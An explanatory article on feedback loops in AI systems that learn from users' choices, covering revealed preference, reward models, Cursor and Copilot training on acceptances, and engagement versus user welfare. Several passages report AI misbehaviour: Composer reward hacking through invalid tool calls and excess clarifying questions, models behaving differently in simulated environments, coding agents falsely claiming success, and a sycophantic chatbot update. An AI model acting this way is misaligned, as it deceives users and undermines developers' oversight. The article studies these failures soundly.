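# Feedback loops in AI systems that learn from their users' choices

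## How AI systems learn from what people choose

Many AI systems change in response to what their users do. A video site records which clips people finish and recommends more like them. A chatbot's developer collects the answers that users marked with a thumbs up and trains the next version to write similar ones. This creates a feedback loop, in which the system's outputs influence what people choose and those choices influence later outputs. Feedback loops also occur in image and text generators, coding assistants, and the tools that banks and hospitals train on their staff's past decisions.

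All of these systems depend on the assumption that people's choices are evidence of what they want. Economists worked with that assumption for decades before engineers adopted it, and learned a good deal about when it holds.

### Revealed and stated preference

Economists call a preference inferred from a choice a *revealed preference*. The American economist Paul Samuelson introduced the theory in 1938. *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory* (Demuynck and Hjertstrand, 2019) explains its principle that a consumer who takes a bundle of goods x when she could also have had y (because y cost no more, for example) reveals that she prefers x to y. Under Samuelson's consistency test, a consumer who has revealed a preference for x over y should not reveal a preference for y over x on another occasion. In 1967 Sydney Afriat extended the theory to a finite list of purchases. He showed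 that if the list contains no contradictory cycle, every bundle can be given a number such that the consumer always bought the highest-numbered bundle she could afford. A machine-learning system that trains on choices similarly fits a numerical score to a log of what people picked.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), Samuelson at first proposed to define preference by choice and so remove mental states from economics. Economists largely did not follow him, and the dominant view today seems to be that a preference is a mental evaluation, for which a choice is only evidence. On that view, a system could predict every click and still be wrong about what its users want, which Samuelson's definition would rule out. Few engineers would defend his definition in the abstract, but they in effect apply it when they give a system no target except clicks.

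Inferring people's preferences from their choices also requires conditions that a shop meets better than a feed does. An economist who knows the prices and a shopper's budget knows what else the shopper could have bought. On a feed, the platform chooses which items to show, and nobody can be sure that the user noticed the ones she passed over. The theory assumes that tastes stay the same between choices, which is doubtful if the system helps shape them.

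The alternative is to ask people for a *stated preference*, which is what they say they want in a survey, a rating or a written instruction. People are not very good at answering, although asking sounds more respectful and more exact. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) had 267 American adults choose between 13 pairs of lotteries and then write instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them. One copy of the agent received a subject's 13 choices and another received the written instructions. On 13 new pairs, the agent with the choices predicted 74 percent of the subject's decisions, and the agent with the instructions predicted 71 percent. An agent needed only two past choices to predict as well as the one with the instructions. The gap disappeared when an AI wrote the instructions instead, so the subjects' difficulty was mostly in putting their preferences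 into words.

The advantage was small, and about a quarter of the subjects did better with their written prompt. Subjects were also close to chance at picking which of the two agents served them better. Ellis and Huang scored both agents on further choices by the same people in the same session, which is the test on which choice data should do best. Their result is good evidence that people's choices predict their further choices, but it doesn't show whether the subjects would have stood by those choices on reflection. That question may hardly arise for lotteries with a small bonus at stake.

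### Why engineers use choices, and which ones

Users' choices are plentiful, cost almost nothing to collect, and come from people who are using the system for their own purposes. The usual alternative for chatbots is to hire annotators, who compare pairs of answers and say which is better. Developers then train the model on those comparisons, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators cost money, and their work needs checking. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) points out that a person who corrects an AI-written email before sending it does so for free and has a reason to get it right. Annotators also follow guidelines that the developer wrote, and *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta, 2025) argues that judgements made this way may not match the priorities of everyday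 users.

For recommendation the argument is long over. Training on clicks, viewing time or likes "remains the de facto practice", in the words of *Behavior Latticing* (2026), and *Compass* (2026) notes that feeds built this way hold users longer than chronological ones. Such measures of use go by the collective name of *engagement*. Other kinds of system log other things:

| System | What it logs | Usual reading |
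|---|---|---|
| Recommendation feed | Clicks, viewing time, likes, shares | The user wants more items like this one |
| Chatbot | Thumbs up or down, heart reactions, follow-up messages, return visits | The answer satisfied the user, or did not |
| Writing assistant | Edits to a draft | The edited text is better than the draft |
| Coding assistant | Accepted and rejected suggestions | The accepted code was useful |
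| Image generator | Which of several images the user enlarges | That image was the best of the set |
| Tool for professionals | Loans granted, candidates hired, treatments given | The professional decided well |

Each entry in the right-hand column is a guess. In an example from *Recommended Selves* (2026), a viewer who watches a video because they hate it leaves the same record as one who enjoys it.

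The signals differ greatly in how often they occur and how much they convey. Deliberate feedback is rare. Han and colleagues found that about 0.1 percent of the Meta AI chatbot's messages received a heart. Passive traces are far more common but harder to interpret. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, recorded the mouse movements and, through webcams, the gaze of 59 crowd workers as they read chatbot answers. With these traces, a model predicted the workers' preferences with 64 percent accuracy, up from 55 percent without them. The gain is real, but the starting accuracy was low and the group was small. Users' follow-up messages can also serve as feedback, for example when they ask for clarification. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, searched two large chat logs for such messages. Training on the content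 of that feedback improved performance on short test questions but not on longer, more complex ones.

Edits are probably the most informative of these signals. Misra and colleagues show that a system can learn from a single edit in three ways. It can learn to imitate the corrected text, to prefer the correction to the draft, or to reduce the amount of rewriting users do. These uses fail under different conditions. For example, if a user fixes only the worst sentence, the corrected text is a poor example to imitate, but the comparison is still valid because the correction is better than the draft.

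In choosing a signal, Meta's team looked for one that was common enough, easy to read as positive or negative, and linked to long-term satisfaction. To test the link to satisfaction, they checked which reactions correlated with users still being active in their second week. A rise of ten percentage points in a new user's share of hearts was associated with 8 percent higher odds of staying, compared with 5 percent for thumbs up, and the team chose hearts. The correlation does not establish that pleasing answers made people stay. The stand-in for satisfaction was also itself a measure of engagement, so passing this test shows that a signal predicts return visits, not necessarily that the answers were good.

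### Once round the loop

*Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (Lerman, 2026) describes a loop in which users' behaviour produces data, the data shapes the algorithm, the algorithm determines what users see, and what they see influences their behaviour. Meta's experiment with hearts illustrates each step.

Users occasionally pressed on one of the chatbot's answers and left a heart, and the company logged the conversation with the reaction. The team assembled a million examples from these logs, each with the recent conversation, the answer, and a label of 1 for a heart or 0 for none. Because hearts were rare, they raised the proportion of positive examples to a tenth. They used this set to train a *reward model*, a separate model that estimates how likely an answer is to earn a heart. They then used its estimate as a *reward*, the number the chatbot is trained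 to increase. The chatbot wrote four candidate answers to a prompt, reward models scored them, and training made the chatbot more likely to write answers like the highest-scoring one. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7, safety 0.3, and hearts either 0.1 or 0.3.

Finally, Meta randomly showed users either one of the new versions or a version trained without hearts. The lighter weighting raised the rate of hearts by 9.7 percent and the heavier one by 28 percent. Deploying the new versions completes the feedback loop, because any hearts users leave afterward come from conversations with a model already trained to earn them. A reward model built on those conversations is therefore trained on different data than the previous one.

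A recommender system follows the same loop, usually faster and with fewer formal steps. In *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Stoecker, Bayer and Weber (2025) describe it as a cycle of prediction, interaction and retraining in which only recommended items receive feedback.

### Loops that change the data and loops that change people

A system's output can feed back into it in several ways. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) classifies these loops by the part of the process that a decision alters. The decision may be to grant a loan, make a diagnosis or recommend a video.

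| Loop | What the decision alters | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who uses the system | Non-native speakers give up on a voice assistant that misunderstands them |
| Machine-learning model | Which cases enter the training data | A lender learns about repayment only from people who got a loan |
| Feature | The measurements of a person | Viewing time depends on what the feed offered |
| Outcome | The result that the system records | A high interest rate makes a default more likely |
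| Individual | The person's own traits or opinions | Readers' views shift toward the news they receive |

Sampling, model and feature loops change the system's data about people, who may themselves stay the same. An individual loop changes the people, and the data may then be accurate, but it describes people the system has influenced. An outcome loop changes what happens to people without changing the people themselves. For example, a borrower defaults because of the interest rate the bank set, even though she is as reliable as she was before. These loops need different remedies. A developer can correct a skewed sample by collecting the missing data, but collecting more data cannot restore an opinion that a feed has already changed.

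Pagan and colleagues illustrate the loops with a simulated platform of 1,000 users in two groups, where a recommender decides whether to show each user one particular item. In the sampling loop, the item interests the first group more, users who do not see it leave, and new users tend to resemble those who remain. The second group shrinks from 504 members to 89. In the individual loop, each recommendation raises a user's interest and each omission lowers it, so moderate differences grow until users split into two camps. In the feature loop, the system starts out underestimating the second group's interest, and new observations gradually correct the error. Feedback is therefore not always harmful. The simulation does not show how common each pattern is, because the researchers chose the rules for how users react.

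Professionals who act on a model's prediction can make it come true or prevent it, sometimes with lives at stake. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, contrast two hospital models. One predicts that a patient will probably die, so doctors withdraw life-saving treatment. The patient dies, and the prediction is recorded as correct. The other predicts that a discharged patient will soon be back, so the hospital arranges follow-up care that keeps the patient well, and the prediction is recorded as wrong. A developer who retrains on these records without accounting for what the staff did will trust the harmful model more and the useful one less.

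### Two formulas

The rest of the subject needs a small amount of mathematics. To learn from choices, a developer must first assume something about how people make them. The standard assumption gives each option i a reward $r_i$ and supposes that a person facing K options picks option i with probability

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2} + \dots + e^{r_K}}$$

This is the Luce choice rule, called the Bradley-Terry model when there are only two options. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) uses it for people who pick one of four generated images. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) uses it for people who choose between two chatbot answers.

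Suppose two answers have rewards of 0.2 and 0. Since $e^{0.2}$ is about 1.22 and $e^0$ is 1, people pick the better answer with probability 1.22/2.22, or about 55 percent. Only the gap between the rewards matters, so rewards of 5.2 and 5 would give the same 55 to 45 split, while a gap of 2 would give 88 to 12. Training a reward model reverses this calculation by finding the rewards under which the logged choices were most probable. Small gaps take a lot of data to detect. A 55 to 45 split differs from an even one by two standard errors only after about 400 choices, which a popular product collects in moments.

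The rule raises the reward for an answer when people favour it, whether because it is correct, because it is long or because it came first. The rule also does not distinguish between users. A log in which every user chooses answer A 55 percent of the time looks the same as one in which 55 percent of users always choose A and 45 percent always choose B.

The other formula describes *preference training*, the step that adjusts a model toward outputs people prefer. Write $\pi(y|x)$ for the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the same probabilities in the starting model. As Rafailov and colleagues set it out, training looks for the $\pi$ that maximises

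$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

The first term is the average reward. The second is a penalty for leaving the starting model: $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old, and β sets the price of moving. The penalty keeps the model among the kinds of answer on which the reward model is accurate, and it protects variety. The problem has an exact solution:

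$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities add up to one. In words, training takes the starting model and multiplies the probability of each answer by its exponentiated reward. An answer that the starting model would never give stays at zero, so the formula describes selection among things the model could already produce.

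A smaller β makes the trained model favor the higher-reward answer more strongly. In the earlier example, the two answers have a reward gap of 0.2. If the starting model gives each answer half the time, then with β at 1 the trained model gives the better one 55 percent of the time, just as often as people pick it. This rises to 88 percent with β at 0.1 and 98 percent with β at 0.05. At 0.05, the model nearly always gives an answer that users favor only slightly overall, and if the 55 percent came from a split population, the other 45 percent of users almost never get the answer they wanted.

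Misra and colleagues apply the formula to edits, treating the effort of rewriting as a negative reward. Ferbach and colleagues derive a reweighting of the same form for image generators whose developers do no preference training and only retrain on the pictures that users picked. A feed that always puts the item with the highest predicted engagement on top corresponds to the limit as β approaches zero.

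### What would count as success

A loop of this kind succeeds if each round brings the outputs closer to considered human judgement, meaning what people would endorse if they had the relevant facts and time to think. This judgement is harder to observe than a click, so researchers have to estimate it from later surveys, expert assessment, or results such as whether a borrower repaid. The outputs can also move further from considered judgement while the logged reward rises, in three main ways. The loop can entrench bias, as when a hiring tool learns from managers who passed over good candidates and then supplies the shortlists for the next managers. It can narrow the output, through the arithmetic that turns 55 percent into 98 percent. And it can favour engagement over quality, as in the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 because it made the chatbot flatter its users.

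## Coding assistants trained on programmers' acceptances

A coding assistant proposes code while a programmer works, usually as grey text that the programmer inserts with the Tab key or dismisses by continuing to type. The programmer generally knows what the code is supposed to do and accepts or rejects each proposal within seconds, so learning from users' choices should work here if it works anywhere. The companies that sell these tools have published a fair amount about how they train on these choices and what went wrong.

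### Learning when to suggest nothing

Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, became Grok Build in November 2026, according to Bonifacic's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026). Its Tab model predicts the programmer's next edit. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, September 2025) explains how Cursor trains the model, which was then handling over 400 million requests a day, on programmers' responses to its suggestions. The aim was to make fewer bad suggestions, because each one interrupts the programmer. A more accurate model solves only part of that problem, because sometimes the code on the screen isn't enough to predict what the programmer will do next, and it is better to suggest nothing.

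GitHub Copilot, an older rival of Cursor, used a filter to determine when to show suggestions. Parth Thakkar, who reverse-engineered Copilot in 2022, found a small separate model that computed a score from 11 features, including the programming language and whether the programmer had accepted the previous suggestion. If the score was below 15 percent, Copilot showed nothing. Cursor's engineers guess that the score estimated the chance of acceptance. They preferred to train the suggestion model itself to withhold suggestions.

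In their simplified account, an accepted suggestion earns a reward of 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the programmer would accept a suggestion with probability p, showing it earns on average

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

A suggestion with p = 0.4 earns 0.15 on average and one with p = 0.1 earns −0.15, so the model does better by showing the first and withholding the second. The break-even point here is 25 percent, but a developer can set it to any value t by giving a reward of 1 − t for an accepted suggestion and −t for a rejected one. The average reward is then p − t, which is positive only when p exceeds t. Nobody has to calculate p, because training makes suggestions more common in situations where they have increased the reward and less common elsewhere. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated and also takes into account the size of a suggestion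 and jumps to other places in the code.

Cursor raises this reward with a policy gradient method. The model's suggestions vary somewhat at random, and training makes the well-rewarded ones more likely. In symbols, with θ for the model's parameters, s for the code on the screen, a for the model's action and J for the average reward, the direction of improvement is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\, r(s,a)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a|s) \,\right]$$

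The gradient on the right is the change in the parameters that would make an action more likely. The formula weights that change by the reward and averages over the current model's actions, so old logs are a problem. Suppose yesterday's version kept proposing to rename a variable, and an overnight update stopped it from doing so. Yesterday's log contains many rejections of a suggestion the model no longer makes and no reactions to what it now proposes instead. Cursor therefore releases each new version to users and collects their responses before taking the next training step. One round takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

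The resulting model made 21 percent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate, so the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). If users had previously accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions, they would now see 79, accept about 30 and reject about 49 instead of 70. Programmers got roughly the same help with fewer interruptions, an improvement that the reward had encouraged.

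GitHub has published similar figures for a Copilot feature that, like Tab, predicts the next edit. Its May 2025 release showed 19 percent fewer suggestions at a 23 percent higher acceptance rate, so the number accepted again stayed about the same. The November release showed even fewer suggestions at an even higher acceptance rate, which by the same arithmetic implies about 4 percent fewer accepted suggestions. Only the April release raised both the number of suggestions shown and the acceptance rate. GitHub based the reward on a large reasoning model's grades rather than live acceptances. The model graded suggestions against written criteria, which staff kept revising. GitHub used users' choices at the end, in A/B tests to decide what to ship. Nearly thirty candidates failed to replace the May model over one summer. GitHub's feedback loop is slower than Cursor's and involves more people.

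### Composer and its two loopholes

Composer is Cursor's agent, a model that takes an instruction, edits files and runs commands. Users keep its code, rewrite it or write back to complain rather than giving a single yes or no, so Cursor has to convert their responses into numerical rewards. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues (March 2026), describes the process. In each round, Cursor collects billions of tokens (word fragments) from users' sessions, calculates the rewards and updates the model. The new version must pass a set of tests, including the company's own benchmark, before release. The round takes about five hours.

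In an A/B test, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28 percent, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 percent, and responses were 10.3 percent faster. The gains are modest, and Cursor published them without sample sizes or margins of error. The first two measures also seem close to the signals used to build the reward, so the gains on them mainly confirm that training improved what it was designed to improve.

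The engineers also reported two cases of *reward hacking*, in which a model raises its measured reward without doing what the reward is meant to measure. The first involved tool calls, the structured requests Composer uses to read files and run commands. Cursor originally discarded any training example that contained an invalid call, and Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Training makes behavior that leads to a bad score less likely. Invalid calls were never scored, so on hard tasks they became more likely relative to behavior that was. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as negative examples. Its engineers don't say how they noticed the problem.

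In the second case, part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made. A clarifying question contains no edit to penalise, so Composer began to ask questions in place of risky edits. Users often welcome a question when their request is ambiguous, but the reward never penalised asking too many, and the rate of editing dropped steeply. The engineers caught the drop through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise the rate.

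Both loopholes work like the zero in the Tab reward. Tab gets zero for showing nothing, so it learns to show nothing when a suggestion would score below zero, as Cursor intended. Composer learned to avoid a score in the same circumstances, when an honest attempt would probably have scored badly, but it did so in two ways that Cursor had not planned for.

### Whether live users expose cheating

Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk with live users but also "harder for the model to get away with". In a simulated task, a model that cheats gets a higher score. People trying to finish their work are less forgiving, so each attempted hack effectively serves as a bug report.

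This is partly right, because simulations have weaknesses that real projects lack. In May 2026, Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* described practice tasks in which the model had to rebuild a feature missing from a program. In one, the model found a leftover cache file and used it to work out a deleted function's signature. In another, it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct an outside company's interface. Federico Cassano, the research lead on Composer 2, said in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that a model can sometimes tell a fake environment from a real one and tries tricks in the fake one. A user's unfinished project is a real environment and doesn't contain an answer for the model to find.

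The evidence that users catch reward hacking is weaker. Cursor found both the clarifying questions and the cheating in simulation through its own monitoring. A user who receives a sensible question has little reason to complain and can't see that the model is asking everybody, because the pattern only shows up across thousands of sessions. Cursor's engineers also say that a higher reward means a better model if the reward truly captures what users want. The argument depends on that condition, and reward hacking happens when it fails.

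Users catch many of the failures they can see. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, used a language model to search 20,574 real sessions for moments when a developer corrected or objected to an agent, and found 16,118 such episodes. In nearly 23 percent of them, the agent had misreported its own work, for instance by claiming success when it had failed. The share of episodes involving misreporting grew over time, even as the overall rate of problems declined. But the method counts only failures that developers objected to, so it misses false reports that they believed. A reward built from developers' reactions would treat those reports as good work.

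### What an acceptance leaves out

A reward can also go wrong without any loophole, because the chance that a programmer accepts a suggestion is a different thing from its value. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, worked out the relation in terms of time. Reading a suggestion costs time whether or not the programmer takes it, and it saves time only if she does. On their analysis it is worth showing when

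$$p > \frac{\text{time to check it} + \text{time spent waiting for it}}{\text{time to write the code oneself} - \text{time to edit the accepted suggestion}}$$

A fixed threshold of 25 percent is therefore right for a suggestion that saves four times what it costs to check. Other suggestions need other thresholds. The following figures are invented, and ignore waiting time:

| | Closing bracket | Function that retries failed downloads |
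|---|---|---|
| Chance of acceptance | 90% | 15% |
| Time to check | 1 second | 20 seconds |
| Time saved if accepted | 2 seconds | 300 seconds |
| Average time gained by showing it | 0.8 seconds | 25 seconds |
| Average reward, p − 0.25 | +0.65 | −0.10 |

Under the simplified reward, a model learns to offer the bracket and withhold the function, even though offering the function saves about thirty times as much time. Cursor's actual reward takes size into account, so it may avoid the worst of this problem. Rewarding time saved directly is difficult because time is hard to predict from the logs. Mozannar and colleagues' best model of how long programmers spent checking a suggestion explained 13 percent of the variation, not much better than guessing the median every time. They used acceptance instead because they could predict it much better.

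The data came from 535 programmers at Microsoft, who saw about 169,000 Copilot suggestions over two weeks. The researchers calculated that their predictor could have hidden the least promising 53 percent of the suggestions, 91 percent of which the programmers had rejected. They estimated that this would have raised the acceptance rate from 22.5 percent to 45.6 percent, but said the second figure was probably too high. Their other figures imply about 38 percent: programmers accepted 225 of every 1,000 suggestions, and hiding 529 would have removed 46 of those, leaving 179 accepted out of 471. By either estimate, the acceptance rate rises steeply without any suggestion getting better, and programmers lose about a fifth of the suggestions they would have accepted. GitHub later built a minimal version of the method into Copilot.

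Mozannar and colleagues then asked what would happen if predicted acceptance also decided which suggestion to show. They took 164 Python exercises with known solutions, cut each solution off after every possible token, and scored the pieces with a model trained to predict acceptance. Every piece was correct as far as it went, so the whole solution was the most useful suggestion. When the model was given at least one line of the solution, the piece it scored highest fell within the first fifth of the full solution in over 60 exercises, and was a single token in at least 40. This happens because the first line of a long suggestion is more likely to be right than the whole, so splitting a good answer into small pieces raises the chance that each is accepted. When the model was given only the task description, its scores showed no such bias toward short pieces. The experiment is small, no programmer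 used the resulting system, and Copilot's own suggestions may have biased the predictor toward short ones.

In *The road to better completions*, GitHub explains that it optimised the original Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate, then realised that this could favour a high volume of simple, short suggestions. It added other targets, including the number of characters that programmers accept and keep. An early attempt at reinforcement learning then produced completions that were too long and padded with comments, until GitHub penalised unnecessary comments.

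Acceptances also vary with the programmer and what they are doing. In an earlier study, Mozannar's team asked 21 programmers to label what they had been doing when each suggestion appeared, such as thinking about their code or checking documentation. Adding those labels raised the accuracy of predicting acceptance from 62 to 84 percent. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) found that accepted suggestions tended to come from developers and projects with a history of accepting. According to Cursor, junior developers accept Tab's suggestions more often than senior developers do, but accept agents' edits less often. A model trained on pooled acceptances gets more of its positive examples from people who accept readily.

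For the same reason, it matters which users supply the training data. Since April 24, 2026, GitHub has trained on the prompts, outputs and feedback of individual Copilot subscribers who don't opt out. GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) exempts accounts provided by a company or other organisation, so the new data leans toward people coding on their own accounts. The Decoder's *GitHub will use Copilot interaction data to train AI models* reports that GitHub's chief product officer defended the change by citing higher acceptance rates after internal training on Microsoft employees' data. Acceptance rates move easily, so the increase is weak evidence of better code.

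### Whether accepted code is good code

*Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026) cites earlier research in which acceptance rates correlated strongly with how productive programmers felt. But programmers' sense of their own productivity may not be accurate, and the effects of code on a project can take months to appear.

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) looked for those effects by comparing 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor between January 2024 and March 2025 with 1,380 similar projects that had not. In the first month, the adopters added three to five times as many lines of code as they otherwise would have, but the gain was gone after two months. Warnings from automatic code checkers rose by 30 percent and the complexity of the code by 41 percent, and both increases lasted. These problems slowed later work. All of the projects adopted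 Cursor before it announced the training of Tab and Composer described above, so the study did not test the effects of that training. It does show that programmers can accept a lot of code that makes their projects harder to maintain.

Rewarding coding agents for code that programmers keep could also favor less secure code. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions with coding agents from developers who agreed to share them. About 59 percent of the code that agents produced made it into a commit, a change saved to the project's history. The figure was 65 percent when the agent wrote practically all of the committed code (vibe coding) and 56 percent when human and agent wrote it together. But vibe-coded commits introduced 0.47 security flaws per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.15 for joint commits and 0.12 for code written by humans alone. A reward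 for surviving code would therefore have scored vibe coding above joint work, even though vibe coding was the least secure of the three. Baumann and colleagues point out that the higher survival rate could come from output that better matched what developers wanted or from less scrutiny. The flaw counts make less scrutiny the more plausible explanation, although people may also choose vibe coding for different kinds of project.

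The survival of code over a longer period is also hard to interpret. Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, found that agents' code did not need more maintenance overall than human code, but that programmers went back to correct it at a 49 percent higher rate. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, followed 854,139 lines in 215 projects and ran the comparison in 88 ways. Code from agents working under a developer's supervision, mostly Copilot, tended to last longer than human code. For Devin, an agent that works autonomously, the result depended on the statistical method. Across projects, its code was modified sooner than human code in 15 of 22 analyses when every line counted as independent evidence, but in only 3 when the analysis allowed for lines in the same project changing together. When Rahman and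 colleagues tested Xia and Miller's finding about corrections on their own data, the result depended on how they classified the purpose of each change.

None of these studies compares a model trained on acceptances with the same model without that training, so they can't establish whether the loop improves or degrades code. They do show that an accepted line looked right to somebody at the time. If the line is still there months later, that is stronger evidence that it is correct, unless nobody has looked at it since.

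### Why code is a favourable case

User feedback arrives within seconds for Tab and usually within an hour for Composer. This speed allows Cursor to train each version on reactions to that same version and to correct a faulty reward before it has shaped many rounds of training. A bank that learns from its loan officers' decisions, by contrast, may wait years to find out whether a borrower repaid. Cursor expects feedback to slow down as agents take on longer tasks and return to the user every few hours or less often. Its engineers hope the feedback will also be clearer, since users will be judging finished work.

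Programmers are also in a good position to judge an assistant's work because they can read the code, run it and see error messages. Someone rating a chatbot's medical advice can't test it this way. In the sessions that Baumann and colleagues collected, users interrupted or pushed back on about half of all turns. This advantage may be shrinking, because vibe coding grew from under 20 percent of sessions in February 2026 to over 50 percent in the most recent months, and a user who hasn't read the code can only judge whether it seems to work.

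Finally, an assistant's developer can check later whether users kept the code they accepted. In *Continually improving our agent harness*, Heule and Katz describe how Cursor tracks a "Keep Rate", the fraction of an agent's changes that remain in the user's code after fixed intervals. Cursor also has a language model read users' replies for signs of satisfaction, such as moving on to the next feature, or dissatisfaction, such as pasting in an error report. Cursor uses both measures to compare versions of the software around its agents, and they can reveal code that a user accepted but soon had to replace. Code with an unnoticed security hole still counts as kept, so the Keep Rate needs tests and security scans alongside it.

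## Why engagement and quality come apart

A programmer who accepts bad code often finds out when it fails, but someone who means to watch one video and watches forty gets no such signal. Even if she regrets it, the system counts the evening as a success and recommends more of the same.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare the platform to the host of a party. A guest absent-mindedly empties a bowl of potato chips. The well-meaning host concludes that she loves chips and refills it, and she goes home wishing she had eaten fewer. Refilling the bowl would have been fine if it had held salad. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that a platform whose only aim was its users' happiness would have the same problem if it treated behaviour as preference. The problem can therefore arise even without advertising, which critics of social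 media often blame because it pays platforms to hold people's attention.

People choose things they don't want partly because they act without thinking and partly because they give the present too much weight. Systems trained on behaviour learn these choices especially well. Lerman points out that fast, emotional reactions are easier to predict than considered ones because they are more frequent and more alike from person to person. These reactions also reflect people's group biases.

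### Two selves and one feed

Kleinberg and colleagues split the user into two selves. The impulsive self, which they call system 1, reacts to whatever is on the screen. The deliberating self, system 2, thinks ahead and decides whether to open the app in the first place. After each item the impulsive self moves first. If the item appealed to it, the user goes straight on to the next one without considering whether to stop. The deliberating self gets a say only when the item did not appeal. Three numbers describe the content:

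- p, its *moreishness*, is the probability that an item appeals to the impulsive self.
- q, its *span*, is the probability, after each item, that the deliberating self still wants another.
- v, its *value*, is what an item is worth on average to the deliberating self while it still wants more.

A fourth number, W, is what the user would have gained by spending the same time on something else.

A session then has two phases. In the first, the deliberating self is still interested. It loses interest with probability 1 − q after each item, so this phase lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each item brings a net gain of v − W. In the second phase the deliberating self has had enough, but the user can't leave until an item fails to hold the impulsive self. That takes another p/(1 − p) items on average. They are worth nothing to her, and each costs her W. Adding the phases gives the expected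 session length T and the expected utility S:

$$T = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p} \qquad\qquad S = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

If S would be negative, the deliberating self doesn't open the app, and both are zero. The platform observes T and never sees S.

### When a longer session is a better one

Take two feeds whose items are equally valuable, with W set to 1. The figures are invented.

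| | Feed A | Feed B |
|---|---|---|
| Span, q | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Moreishness, p | 0 | 0.9 |
| Value, v | 3 | 3 |
| Items the user wants | 10 | 5 |
| Items she watches | 10 | 14 |
| Her utility | 20 | 1 |

A platform that compared the feeds by session length would choose B, which gives the user a twentieth of the benefit she would get from A. If B's moreishness were 5/6 instead of 0.9, she would watch 10 items on either feed, and the platform could not tell the feeds apart by session length, even though her utility would be 20 on A and 5 on B.

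Suppose the platform keeps making B more moreish. At p = 10/11 she watches 15 items and gains nothing, and above that she stops opening the app. The platform's engineers would see engagement climb and then drop to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues use this to explain why a platform's heaviest users are often the ones who quit "cold turkey". They prove that whenever only moreishness varies, the level that maximises engagement leaves the user with zero utility.

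A little moreishness can still be good for the user if it comes with better content. Suppose that on feed B an item's value rises with p, so that v = 3 + p. Her utility rises from 10 when p is 0 to about 11.5 when p is 0.55, because the items are more enjoyable and she overstays only slightly. As p increases further, her utility falls while her sessions keep getting longer, until she is watching nearly 20 items for no benefit. Engagement is therefore a good guide to her utility only until p reaches 0.55.

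Engagement can also be misleading when no impulsive self is involved. If p is 0, a short video course with v = 3 and q = 0.8 keeps the user for 5 items and gives her a utility of 10. A padded version with v = 1.5 and q = 0.9 keeps her for 10 items and gives her a utility of 5. She stays longer because the padded version takes longer to teach her what she came to learn. Kleinberg and colleagues show that the most engaging content can be worse for the user than the best available content only if it is more moreish, or if it has a longer span and a lower value.

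They also show that engagement is a safe target when no item is very moreish and all items are about equally valuable. If every item has a value of 3 and p never exceeds 0.05, their bound implies that maximising engagement lowers the user's utility by at most about 0.16, which is trivial next to the 20 she gets from feed A. So the case for ranking by engagement depends on the kind of content the platform carries, which can't be inferred from session length.

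Kleinberg and colleagues simplify by assuming that the content stays the same throughout a session, that it does not change the user's tastes, and that she can correctly estimate what a visit will be worth to her. They also assume that the deliberating self's preferences are the real ones. Many people would agree about the fortieth video, but someone who unwinds with silly clips and feels vaguely guilty afterward isn't obviously mistaken about what she wanted. The model establishes that engagement and utility can diverge even when a platform means well, but how far they diverge on any actual platform has to be measured.

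### What it costs a user to steer the feed

A user who knows that her feed learns from her choices might try to retrain it by skipping items she wishes she didn't want. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) analyzes when this is worthwhile. In the paper's model, the user's deliberating self decides whether to engage with an item, and her impulsive self decides for how long. The algorithm is optimized for long engagement and updates its estimate of the user after each response.

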